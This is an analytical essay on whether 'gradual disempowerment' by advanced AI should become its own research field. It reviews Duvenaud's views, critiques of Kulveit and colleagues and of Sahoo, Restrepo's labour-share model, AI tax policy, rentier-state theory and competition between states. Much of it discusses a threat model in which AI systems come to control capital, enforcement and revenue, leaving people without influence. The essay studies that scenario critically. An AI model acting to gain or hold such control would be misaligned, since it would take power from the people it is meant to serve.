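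It is also uncertain how far these averages apply to gradual disempowerment. An economist could study the disappearance of wages while citing only economics journals, and the measure would not count the paper as novel. The main counterexamples are recent and few. ICML accepted the paper that named the subject, and Restrepo wrote his chapter for a conference volume of the influential US National Bureau of Economic Research. But economists' complaints are not about machine learning referees, and a conference volume devoted to transformative AI is an easier place to publish an unusual model than a general journal.

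Even if the penalties are real, it is not obvious that they favour a separate field. The Australian penalty fell on proposals that spanned distant subjects. A proposal on gradual disempowerment would do so whether or not its author belonged to a new field, and it would often go to the same funders. A field could offer friendlier referees at its own journals, but it would need its own money to avoid the council's judgement. A political scientist who studies one part of the question in the usual terms of political science may escape the penalty. But that paper would leave out the rest of the process, so the third premise is only as strong as the case for studying the links together.

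Bias may not be the main reason for the neglect. Duvenaud suggested to 80,000 Hours that earlier scholars paid the subject little attention partly because it mattered little while societies needed people. If he is right, existing disciplines will probably take more interest as AI makes the question urgent. That would weaken the case for a separate field, though the interest may come too late.

### Posts and careers

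The fourth premise is about whether researchers stay with the subject after their first paper or workshop. Nobody seems to have collected data on this, so the evidence comes mostly from Duvenaud's career.

Duvenaud can work on gradual disempowerment because he does not have to worry about his next job. In an interview with Filan (2025), just after a year and a half on sabbatical at Anthropic, he said that he had tenure and some reputation, and wanted to use that freedom to work on things that people had no other incentive to work on. He later told 80,000 Hours that this is what tenure is for, and that his university explicitly encourages it, even where a professor has no particular expertise. A doctoral student or a lecturer on a short contract could not safely make the same choice.

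One of Duvenaud's projects shows how thinly staffed this research is. He, Alec Radford, who is one of the creators of GPT, and a few others are training language models on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. They can then test their forecasting method by having a model predict the headlines of 1940, before using the same method on the future. Preparing the text is slow because misdated documents keep introducing later knowledge. By Duvenaud's account, Radford was more or less unemployed and doing research for fun. Duvenaud thought that someone with time to build an organisation should probably take the project over, and suggested a person who had just sold a company. A research area with proper posts would not have to look for such volunteers.

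Some researchers leave the subject for AI companies rather than for an older academic topic. Duvenaud said that colleagues who believed AGI was possible and perhaps near have made this move, which leaves universities with a larger share of people who dismiss the idea. He compared this to evaporative cooling, in which a liquid gets colder because its hottest molecules escape. He thinks gradual disempowerment is basically beyond the companies' scope, although they can help by publishing data on how people use their systems.

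Technical alignment research has expanded quickly without waiting for universities to create departments. Duvenaud told Filan that alignment science at Anthropic had been much smaller and more experimental a year and a half before, and now had many capable people. He noted that Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, no longer considered technical alignment particularly neglected, but what comes after AGI still seemed to him very neglected. This growth fits the premise, because alignment research expanded at Anthropic when the company created jobs for it. A company has much more reason to hire people who make its models reliable than to pay for research into whether competition between companies will push people out of the economy.

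A better objection is that founding a field does not create jobs either. According to Jacobs, the safest jobs are in subjects that hire their own graduates. MacInnes can present his work on competition and welfare to a political science department as political science. If he had trained in post-AGI studies, it is hard to say which department would consider him. Working within an existing discipline may therefore be the safer career for a young researcher, even if it means framing the question to suit an employer.

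Supporters of a field could instead seek money from foundations and non-profits, and even a few fellowships or research institutes would help. Such funding can end when a donor's interests change, but it would at least pay people to keep working on the whole problem. The premise is plausible if it means only that the work needs dedicated posts, whether in a new centre or in an economics department. A permanent post for an economist to study the loss of human influence would meet much of that need.

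Enjoyment, as well as pay, draws people back to familiar work. Duvenaud said his greatest fear about the forecasting project was that he would spend his time on enjoyable technical problems instead of the ones that matter. He already had tenure when he said this, so a secure post would not remove the temptation, but colleagues who expected progress on the original question might.

### What Duvenaud wants

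Duvenaud's statements seem to conflict. After the Vancouver workshop, he spoke of beginning to build a new field of research. A few weeks after the workshop, he told 80,000 Hours that he was an amateur in sociology, history and economics, and that he had come on the podcast partly to offer an analysis so naive that experts would be provoked into doing better. He probably didn't change his mind in so short a time.

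His criticism of economists is easiest to read as a call to embed the study of gradual disempowerment in economics. He says that economists are not doing their job, which implies that the future of human labour is part of that job. If they took his advice and published better models in their own journals, he would have no grounds for complaint.

He also wants debate across disciplines, which separate fields would not provide. He was most pleased in Vancouver that MacInnes had taken a position clear enough to rebut, and that Patell had applied to attend in order to rebut it. He was happy to have provided the venue and hoped for more exchanges like this. An economist and a political scientist who each publish only within their own discipline might never read each other, let alone disagree in public.

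In the full sentence about a new field, as quoted by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the first step is to bring together people from different disciplines so that the group can find the expertise it needs. The next steps are to work out the important disagreements and open questions, and to begin on the field itself. Commenting on the workshop, the institute said that no single field can answer these questions. If so, a new field couldn't either, and its founders would still need people who know economics or political science better than they do.

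By "field", Duvenaud seems to mean little more than a group of people who work on the same questions and respond to one another. In the podcast he calls the Vancouver talks the beginnings of a field, but he also uses the phrase "its own little new field" for experiments in which language models play the inhabitants of a small village or economy. Those experiments are a new method with some people working on it.

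The most reasonable interpretation is that Duvenaud wants both, with experts from existing disciplines taking up the problem first and a field growing out of their meetings and arguments. This is a reconstruction, since he has not said what should happen if economists decline to take part. On this reading, he accepts the first premise and part of the second, because he thinks the questions need several kinds of expertise and that economists have been avoiding one of those questions. He has not argued that referees make the work impossible, and his praise of tenure suggests he thinks universities already protect some of it.

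Duvenaud's plan depends on experts from other fields coming to the workshops, but the ones in Vancouver and San Diego were attached to machine learning conferences, when few sociologists or historians would be in town. He also worried that the Vancouver meeting would give the impression that "experts are calmly handling the situation". If outsiders believed that, the economists and historians he hoped to provoke would have less reason to join in.

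## Isolation and jargon as costs of a separate field

The main argument against a separate field is that if economists and historians stay away from it, its members will have to check one another's work and will do it badly. No one seems to have published a full version of this argument as it applies to gradual disempowerment, so the steps below are a reconstruction.

### How isolation would develop

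Isolation starts with vocabulary. Douglas lists the most common objections to gradual disempowerment, and the first is that humans can rely on "the strategy-stealing assumption". The assumption is that whatever AI systems do to gain wealth or influence, people can do too with AI systems of their own, much as someone who buys an index fund earns the market's return without knowing how to pick shares. An economist could test that claim by asking whether ordinary owners earn the same returns as the most sophisticated investors, but she couldn't tell from the name that it has anything to do with returns.

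Most outsiders will not learn such terms, so editors in the field will find referees who know the literature mainly among the people who write it. These referees may be strict and honest and will catch many errors, but they are less likely to catch a mistake that they all make.

Suppose each of a paper's three referees has a 60 per cent chance of missing a certain error. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss it about 22 per cent of the time. If they share the same training and blind spot, the chance that all three miss it is still 60 per cent, and adding more referees of the same kind will not reduce it.

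Eventually an outside expert reads one of the papers and finds an elementary mistake about her own subject. She will reasonably trust the rest of the paper less, including the parts she cannot check. She may also tell her colleagues not to bother reading it, and then even fewer outsiders will learn the vocabulary.

A separate field can avoid isolation and jargon by defining its terms and inviting outside referees. Established disciplines have these problems too. Economists use "rent" and "utility" in ways outsiders regularly misread, and they write mostly for other economists. But there are many thousands of economists, and some make their careers by refuting others. A few dozen people who have met at the same workshops have less reason to refute each other. A new field's small size may therefore be as much of a risk as its jargon, and that risk would shrink if the field grew. Older fields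 such as ecological economics, which has had its own journal for decades, are a better test of whether isolation lasts.

### Three terms in other words

Translating a private vocabulary is one way to find out how much it matters. If a term can be translated without losing any meaning, it takes up readers' time for no benefit. The translations here are also reconstructions.

Douglas uses "civilisational alignment" for the task of making civilisation serve people before it "ceases to need us". A political scientist would call most of this accountability. She would ask how citizens reward or punish those who govern them, and how much of that power remains once a government can do without their taxes and labour. Accountability is the better term in one respect, because an author who uses it has to say who answers to whom. Voters can't remove a civilisation as they can a government, and people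 disagree about what they would want from it.

The translation is narrower than the original, because accountability usually concerns governments, whereas Douglas also has markets and culture in mind. He includes the influence of institutions on what citizens want, but political scientists study that too, as political socialisation. The new term mainly adds the claim that researchers should study both directions of influence together, which an author could say in a sentence.

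"Hierarchical agency" is harder to translate. Economists have a theory of how owners get managers to do what they want, and how managers do the same with their staff, when each side knows things the other does not. A chain of such relationships looks like a hierarchy of agents. But the usual model begins with individuals whose aims are fixed, and "the firm" is only a name for the result of their interactions. Douglas wants to treat the firm as an agent too, with aims that may belong to none of its employees and that can change what its employees want. The economic model leaves out the possibility that an institution could seek influence without anyone inside it intending that. Philosophers already debate whether groups can be agents in their own right, but the mathematics Douglas hopes for would be new.

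The third term is "misaligned culture", which Kulveit and colleagues use for a culture that has stopped serving people. Researchers who study cultural evolution would speak of maladaptive customs, which spread even though they make the people who hold them less likely to survive or have children. The two ideas are close but use different standards. Contraception reduces the number of children people have, yet most people who use it are glad of it. A warlike code of honour might help a group expand while making most of its members miserable. An author who replaces "misaligned" with "maladaptive" must therefore say separately what is good for people.

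That is clearer, and "customs that spread although they reduce human welfare" covers nearly everything the term was meant to convey. It leaves out the possibility that machines could pass norms to one another without any human holding them. Existing models generally assume that those who hold a custom are the ones it helps or harms. A specialist in cultural evolution could do interesting work by changing that assumption, without needing a new vocabulary.

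Of the three terms, only "hierarchical agency" has a good claim to its own name. The other two take time to learn and are also misleading, because "aligned" suggests that there is an agreed target. Political scientists and economists have worked extensively on what to do when there isn't one.

### An exchange between Douglas and Greenblatt

Jargon can confuse insiders as well as outsiders. In his list of projects published on 29 May 2025, Douglas suggested building AI systems that complement people instead of replacing them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that he did not understand why this would help, since full automation would presumably follow quickly anyway. Douglas replied that the period when a person working with an AI outperforms an AI alone is especially useful and therefore worth prolonging.

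Greenblatt still could not see how this would reduce gradual disempowerment, because the forces Douglas described would apply almost as strongly as long as AI companies kept much of the control. He said he could not hold in his head a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that both made sense to him and matched the paper, and that he might be missing something.

Although he doubted that the threat would kill huge numbers of people, he had written his own post on possible remedies, *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, so he was not a hostile reader. Unfamiliar words cannot be the whole explanation either, because he knew the vocabulary of AI safety. His post describes the concern as most humans losing power, or even dying, because their labour is no longer valuable, a description that an economist would understand at once.

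But Greenblatt's description leaves out much of what Douglas thinks is important. Douglas complains that some readers think the paper is mainly about competition and miss other dynamics that are "slightly harder to articulate". He thinks society already contains patterns that tend to gain influence, even where competition does not reward them. Technology can also make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do. He worries that readers who reduce the problem to competition will think controlling competition would solve it. He admits the paper did not explain this perfectly.

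One comment is weak evidence, and Douglas thought some of the remaining disagreement came from deeper assumptions that would be hard to resolve in a comment thread. Still, if a well-informed reader cannot tell what the model is, a political scientist who wants to test it will struggle too. A good referee from any discipline would have asked for a plainer statement of the model, but referees who already shared the paper's assumptions might not have noticed it was missing.

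### What sociologists would have asked

Jedlička's critique appeared more than a year after Kulveit and colleagues released their paper. He objects that nothing in the scenarios counteracts the losses, as part of a broader criticism that the paper is technologically determinist, meaning it treats technology as developing by its own logic while society merely undergoes the results. He lists several social processes that could redirect events.

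A sociologist of social movements refereeing Kulveit and colleagues' paper would almost certainly have raised Jedlička's point about organised resistance. His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in their 2023 contract. He adds that the people who lose work to AI are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but on Jedlička's reading they assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution, and a referee would have wanted evidence for that.

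A specialist in comparative politics would have questioned whether disempowerment would be "global and permanent". Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its strong workers' rights and social security, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control how quickly AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition will force slow adopters to catch up, but they would then have to explain why rich countries that have traded with one another for decades still have such different labour laws.

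Jedlička's other points would probably have led to additions rather than corrections. He argues that a technology's effects depend on how people interpret it, just as a bank can fail because customers wrongly believe it is failing and withdraw their money. People's interpretations could hinder or help disempowerment. For example, those who believe it is inevitable might stop resisting it. His psychological evidence is also mixed. Some people may rebel against AI systems that limit their freedom, while others become attached to AI companions and defend them.

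Jedlička's most ambitious idea is the "social singularity", an upheaval set off by the expectation of advanced AI, perhaps before the technology arrives. He proposes it as a new distinction, so no referee could have faulted Kulveit and colleagues for leaving it out. People who criticise a new area from an established discipline also coin terms, as he does here. He acknowledges that he does not specify when each process would be decisive, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

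A separate field cannot have caused these omissions, because no such field existed. Machine learning referees reviewed the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Kasirzadeh, whose scenario Jedlička criticises on much the same grounds, published it in *Philosophical Studies*, an established philosophy journal. He notes that her other work does consider the social factors he finds missing. So arguments about society can pass review in two existing disciplines and still not satisfy a critic who knows sociology. Researchers who adopt the lens in the wrong discipline may overlook the same things as researchers in an isolated field.

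### A paper on policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper, tries to explain how the political part of gradual disempowerment would work. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Sahoo expects that AI systems that help allocate public money will favour whatever attracts attention. Sahoo also expects that governments will come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and delegate more decisions, and that the experts who could have taken those decisions back will leave or lose their skills.

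Political scientists would recognise the starting point, since they have long studied whether voters reward relief after a disaster more than preparation for it. But many would deny the premise that institutions have historically aimed to maximise human welfare. They would also have to learn a lot of vocabulary, since an appendix introduces seven concepts, including the "capacity inversion problem" and "legitimacy laundering".

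Sahoo represents the loss of expertise with an equation. Let C be the capacity of human institutions to challenge AI recommendations, and D the share of decisions that they delegate, between 0 and 1. Each year:

C next year = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An institution that delegates everything and stops using its skills therefore loses 17 per cent of its capacity a year. Delegation also increases as capacity falls. Sahoo reports that human capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other rates, and treats as robust the finding that such a point exists in every case.

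However, the equation has no term for recovery. The expression in brackets can never be greater than 1, so capacity cannot rise, whatever positive rates one chooses. The decline is therefore an assumption, and testing other rates cannot confirm it. Sahoo also reports that a thorough redesign of institutions would let capacity recover, which the equation as printed does not allow. A political scientist would want it to include hiring and training, since governments do sometimes rebuild agencies they have neglected. The equation also does not specify the point of no return, so the timing is left open. If capacity fell by 17 per cent a year, it would reach half its initial level in about four years and 5 per cent in about sixteen.

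The rates need better support. Sahoo bases the decline of unused skills partly on a claim that complex cognitive skills deteriorate by 10 to 20 per cent a month. The work cited for this is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", which suggests that it did not study professional expertise and found no decay. Even a loss of 10 per cent a month would come to about 72 per cent a year, far more than the 9 per cent in the equation. Sahoo also cites an article whose title is about superintelligence and corporate capitalism for the loss of ability when an organisation changes its staff. Titles can mislead, but a referee who knew the research on organisations would have asked where these figures came from.

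The historical evidence is a study of the US federal budget. According to Sahoo, annual spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86 per cent of all federal spending to about 52 per cent. Those figures imply a total budget of roughly $175 billion in both years, but the federal government spends trillions. Perhaps the percentages refer only to the programmes that Sahoo counted. Even then, a political scientist would want a list of those programmes and some reason to attribute the fall to lost expertise rather than, for example, a change in which party controlled Congress. The government also did not hand its budget decisions to AGI in those years, so the study could support only one step of the argument.

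Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and that one country's budget is a narrow test. The paper also suggests measures that political scientists could collect, such as how long experts stay in agencies that work on prevention. It cites a fair amount of research on organisations, but satisfying referees in that discipline would be much harder.

Every discipline produces weak papers, and one does not discredit a whole area. But a political science journal would probably have sent this one to a referee who knew the size of the federal budget, and a small new area may not have such a referee.

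### Isolation in neighbouring communities

There is too little research on gradual disempowerment to measure how isolated it is. The closest evidence is about AI safety, which deals largely with controlling advanced systems, and AI ethics, which deals with fairness and accountability in the systems people already use.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers in 12 conference series between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same community. If people had chosen their co-authors at random, the figure would have been about half at most.

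AI ethics and AI safety researchers often use different words for related problems. When they want to know how a system reaches its decisions, ethics researchers speak of transparency and safety researchers speak of interpretability. Each side also has a reason to discount the other. In Roytburg and Miller's account, ethics researchers argue that speculative catastrophes distract from present harms, while engineers find calls for justice hard to turn into instructions for building a model. Because the two sides also disagree about priorities, a shared vocabulary would not resolve their differences.

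The separation is less complete than it looks from the figure of 83.1 per cent. By the same keyword method, 51 per cent of researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both communities. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people hold the network together, because the best-connected 5 per cent of researchers lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so nearly all of this concentration arises because some researchers have many co-authors. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each side are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

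Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, so people who never write together may still read and review one another's work. Their study supports the first part of the isolation argument, that researchers with their own vocabulary tend to work among themselves, but it does not test whether those researchers' errors last longer.

A smaller study of AI safety alone gives a more mixed picture. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science doctoral students, maps the network of researchers who wrote 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. The students found the leading AI companies "surprisingly insular", but universities were at the centre of the network, and researchers with several affiliations connected its different parts. The students thought AI safety looked less like a unified field than a "trading zone", in which different kinds of institution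 exchange work without merging. These results are preliminary, because the students were still asking readers to check their data.

Separate communities also have some choice about how they treat each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways AI ethics and AI safety researchers can relate to each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. They favour critical bridging, with a focus on particular problems that can connect the two groups. Gradual disempowerment could be one of these problems, because it concerns both who holds power over existing institutions, which interests many ethics researchers, and the permanent loss of human control, which interests many safety researchers. A new field would lose this ability to connect them if its founders defined it mainly by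 its distance from both groups.

### New words and friendly referees

Defenders of a separate field could reply that new things need new names. "Zero-sum" began as a technical term in game theory, and it was useful to outsiders because it had an exact definition: whatever one player gains, the others lose. "Hierarchical agency" might spread too if someone worked out the mathematics. For now, outsiders cannot tell whether it refers to something researchers have discovered or something they hope to discover. The other two terms are easier to replace, since authors can write "accountability" or "harmful customs" when that is what they mean and then explain what they are adding.

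Another reply is that early ideas need some protection from reviewers. If reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions as much as some economists say, they may reject an idea before anyone has had time to improve it. If a sociologist had insisted that Kulveit and colleagues deal properly with social movements, comparative politics and psychology, they might not have published the paper that Jedlička criticises. His own paper covers only a selection of social processes, for lack of space, and names economics, anthropology and law among the subjects that could add more.

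Douglas's offer to comment on one-page research plans gives early ideas some modest shelter. He promised to answer even "pretty scrappy attempts", and he had received seven of the ten plans he was expecting when he last updated the post. Such comments help a newcomer develop an idea without certifying that it is right. The risk is that the same friendly readers will later decide which results count as established. Sahoo's suggestion that repeated crises use up the experts whom governments need for planning deserved such encouragement, but the budget figures needed a referee who had worked with federal budgets.

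## How economics, political science and alignment would each take up the question

Suppose that AI firms come to pay most of the taxes in a democracy. Would its citizens keep their influence over the government? Economists, political scientists and alignment researchers can all study this with methods they already use, but each group would first turn it into a different question. Kulveit and colleagues ask it in roughly this form, as one step in their argument about redistribution. Most of the other researchers discussed here do not ask it, so applying their work to it requires inference.

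### How much revenue would still come from work

An economist would probably begin with the labour share, which is total wages divided by total output. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it has stayed around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. If a government taxed all income at the same rate, workers would provide about 60 per cent of its revenue and owners of capital the rest. AI firms could become the main taxpayers only if the labour share fell far below that level.

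In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to the labour share in an economy with AGI. He assumes that computing power, or compute, keeps growing without limit and that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of it can do the job as well as a person. That amount may be enormous. Restrepo thinks that enough compute could make up even for a therapist's human touch, though it might cost too much to be practical.

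He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science, making decisions, policing and national security. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and the work of judges, can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows.

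Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone ran the power stations while machines did everything else, growth in compute would give the economy more and more of everything except electricity, until the best use of extra compute was to run power stations. Restrepo uses the same reasoning to answer the argument from comparative advantage. People may keep working alongside machines, but machines will eventually be able to relieve every bottleneck.

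If all work is bottleneck work, the model then reduces to a short equation:

output = A × (Q + H)

A worker earns as much as the compute needed to replace her would produce. The labour share is therefore H ÷ (Q + H), where Q is the economy's compute and H is the compute it would take to replace every human worker. This share approaches zero as Q grows, because H changes only with the population and its skills. Supplementary jobs that people still do don't prevent this, since nobody will pay more for such work than it would cost to automate it.

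The following figures are invented. A is 1, H is 100, and the government takes a quarter of all income.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Tax from workers | Tax from compute | Workers' share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 225 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 25 | 2,475 | 1% |

The workers in the last row are no poorer than those in the first and pay just as much tax, but they have lost nearly all their power to hurt the government by stopping work. A general strike would cost it half its revenue in the first row and 1 per cent in the last.

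The change is even greater when compared with today's economy. A common textbook model multiplies labour and machines together, so there is no output if nobody works. Restrepo's equation for the economy after AGI adds them, so machines can produce output without workers. He concludes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". His model therefore explains one way that citizens could lose influence more precisely than "Gradual Disempowerment" does.

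In *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes it possible to argue rigorously about its effects. Readers can also put numbers into the model. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can manage about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then perform between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. If AI needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's work, the world's compute would have to grow by a factor of between 80,000 and 8 million before the labour share in his equation fell to a half.

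AI might need far less compute than that, and Restrepo does not give a date. He cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. The labour share would then be practically zero on any of these assumptions. The model is much more informative about where the economy would end up than about the next thirty years.

It does distinguish two ways of getting there. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worth the cost, and wages adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate each task as soon as they can, and a group of workers suddenly earns less when its last task is automated. For the tax question, this difference could affect whether citizens resist in time. Sudden losses give people a clear reason to organise, perhaps while the government still needs most of them, whereas a slow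 decline might never give them one.

Some analysts reject the premise that the labour share will fall. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Long (2026) considers worries about the tax base overstated and advises governments not to change it on the assumption that labour income will decline. The labour share has been stable for a century, which supports this view, but earlier machines always left some essential work that only people could do. Restrepo's first assumption is that AGI will not. The disagreement is about that assumption, which the historical figures cannot test.

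### What the government would tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, take the next step, from wages to revenue. When a government raises the tax on work, it collects more from each hour but people work fewer hours, so there is a limit to what it can collect. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to what they keep of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the government can raise up to 46 per cent of output from a labour tax when the labour share is 60 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood put US tax revenue at about 25 per cent of output. A labour tax could not raise that much if the labour share fell below about 29 per cent, and even at 29 per cent the rate would have to be 87.5 per cent. Governments would therefore need other revenue long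 before human work disappeared.

In *The future of tax policy*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing consumption at first, rather than the profits of AI firms, because a tax on the ordinary return to capital discourages investment. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent could replace all current US taxes. They add that governments should distinguish services for final users from productive investment, so a household might pay tax on its use of an AI assistant, for example, while a factory would not.

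Under a consumption tax, citizens would still pay whenever they bought something, though much of the money might have come from the government. They might continue to think of themselves as taxpayers, or they might see that the state was taking back part of what it had given them. Economists can calculate how much the tax would raise under either belief, but whether it would give citizens any influence over the government is a political question.

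Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly once AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for purposes unrelated to human consumption. They compare the problem to a harvest, where taking too much now means less will grow for later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 per cent.

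A tax policy can be optimal for human consumption and still leave people with very little control of the economy. Suppose that the capital earns 10 per cent a year, the tax takes 4 per cent of the stock, and AI systems reinvest the rest. The stock then grows by 6 per cent a year and after 50 years is about 18 times as large. Annual tax revenue grows by the same factor, so people could be very rich. But AI systems still control all of the remaining stock, and people depend on a tax that someone must be able to enforce against those systems.

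### The institutions that economists assume

Both models assume institutions that gradual disempowerment could undermine. In Restrepo's model, markets are competitive, everyone earns what they add to output, and owners keep what they own. He uses these assumptions to show that AGI cannot reduce total wages below their pre-AGI level. If it did, he argues, some workers could do better by withdrawing to a zone without AGI and producing as they did before.

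Such a zone would need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but argues that even if wages fell, the combined income from work and these resources would not, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That ownership has to be enforced, however, and he lists policing and national security among the bottlenecks that machines will take over. Owners would then depend on a force that no longer needs human recruits. Kulveit and colleagues regard human soldiers and police as a check on governments because they can refuse orders. In Restrepo's equation, their replacement appears only as an increase in output.

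Korinek and Lockwood assume a government that gives equal weight to everyone's welfare. This is a standard way to find the best tax, but it leaves out the possibility that the government stops caring about people's welfare. With no labour income at all, the ideal policy in their model is an almost unlimited consumption tax with equal payments to everyone. Differences in wealth would then no longer affect what people could buy. Korinek and Lockwood present this as a limiting case that practical difficulties rule out. Still, a political scientist would notice that everyone in it lives on a government payment and nobody has independent means to oppose the government.

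These omissions come from the purpose of the models, and economics does have ways to study power. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled rulers who give poorer citizens the vote because the rulers fear a revolution and the citizens would not believe a mere promise of future payments. An economist could use the same approach to ask what rulers would concede if AI made revolution impossible. They might well concede much less than the payments Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

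Economists working on AI also list power among their research topics. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, name nine "Grand Challenges", including decision-making power, income distribution, information flows and human well-being. In a passage Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, they admit that "economic models are struggling to keep pace" with AI. According to McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton discuss how AI could concentrate political as well as economic power, while Betsey Stevenson writes about meaning, trust and social cohesion. Although an agenda item is not yet a result, these economists clearly consider the subject part of their discipline.

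### What oil states can teach about AI revenue

A political scientist would ask whether a government that does not need its citizens' money still has to answer to them. The main evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. In the theory that Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed in the 1980s, people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money. The government can also use its own income to buy the support of the groups it most needs, such as the army and wealthy families.

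Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to argue that AI revenue would weaken democracy, but they do not examine how strong the evidence is, which political scientists have disagreed about for decades. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that states more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other characteristics.

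Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may differ from other states in ways that long predate the oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before it found oil. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using records that go back to 1800 for some countries. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil and minerals.

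Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. During that decade many governments took control of their oil industries, and the money began to go to the rulers.

If Andersen and Ross are right, a rich industry's effect on democracy depends on how much of its income the government controls. A democracy with large AI firms would have to tax them to support citizens who have lost their wages, but doing so would bring it closer to the condition in which oil states became harder to democratise.

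Much of the evidence in this dispute is about whether oil keeps dictatorships in power, whereas the tax question is whether AI revenue would weaken an existing democracy. Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil. Several countries with leading AI firms are also long-established democracies, so the experience of the Gulf monarchies might make the danger look greater than it is.

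In other respects, evidence from oil states may understate the danger. Most of these states still need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, even if they recruit some abroad, whereas a government with capable AI might need hardly any. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a government could predict and shut down protests before they had any effect. No oil state has been able to do this reliably, so the data cannot show what would happen if one could.

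Experiments can test part of the theory without waiting for a country to be transformed. In an Indonesian experiment reported in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler encouraged some citizens to think of their local government's budget as coming from taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor how the government spent the money. A similar experiment could compare a consumption tax with a tax on AI firms to find out whether people would still feel like taxpayers, which Korinek and Lockwood's proposals leave open. It would measure what citizens want to do, but not whether a government would respond.

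Rentier-state theory also has to account for AI firms being able to move abroad and lobby for lower taxes, which oil cannot do. A government that collects money from 100 million workers needs most of them to comply without force, and Kulveit and colleagues count this as one source of citizens' influence. If it collects most of its revenue from five firms, it has to keep those firms willing to pay and to stay. The influence that citizens lose might therefore go to the firms' owners, at least while those owners are human and make the decisions. That would be a great loss for most people, but it would be oligarchy rather than the disempowerment of humanity.

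### Competition between states

In Vancouver, MacInnes described the danger that competition between states might prevent a government from looking after its citizens even if it wanted to. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which he wrote with Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, gives the wider theory that this competition puts pressure on how states are organised internally, and that new technology can change which forms of organisation succeed. On this view, treating citizens well is partly a competitive advantage, and whether it remains one depends on the technology.

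A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates the argument. Two rival governments each choose between protecting their citizens' welfare and squeezing their citizens for money to spend on AI and weapons. If both protect welfare, each scores 3. If both squeeze, each scores 1. If only one squeezes, it gains an advantage and scores 5, while its rival scores 0.

Each government scores more by squeezing its citizens, whatever the other does, so both squeeze and score 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both protected their citizens. In an age when armies and factories needed healthy, educated people, a government that squeezed its citizens would weaken itself, and it might score only 2 against a rival that protected its own. Two governments that were already protecting their citizens would then have no reason to change. AI could raise the 2 to a 5 by making the state's strength independent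 of its people.

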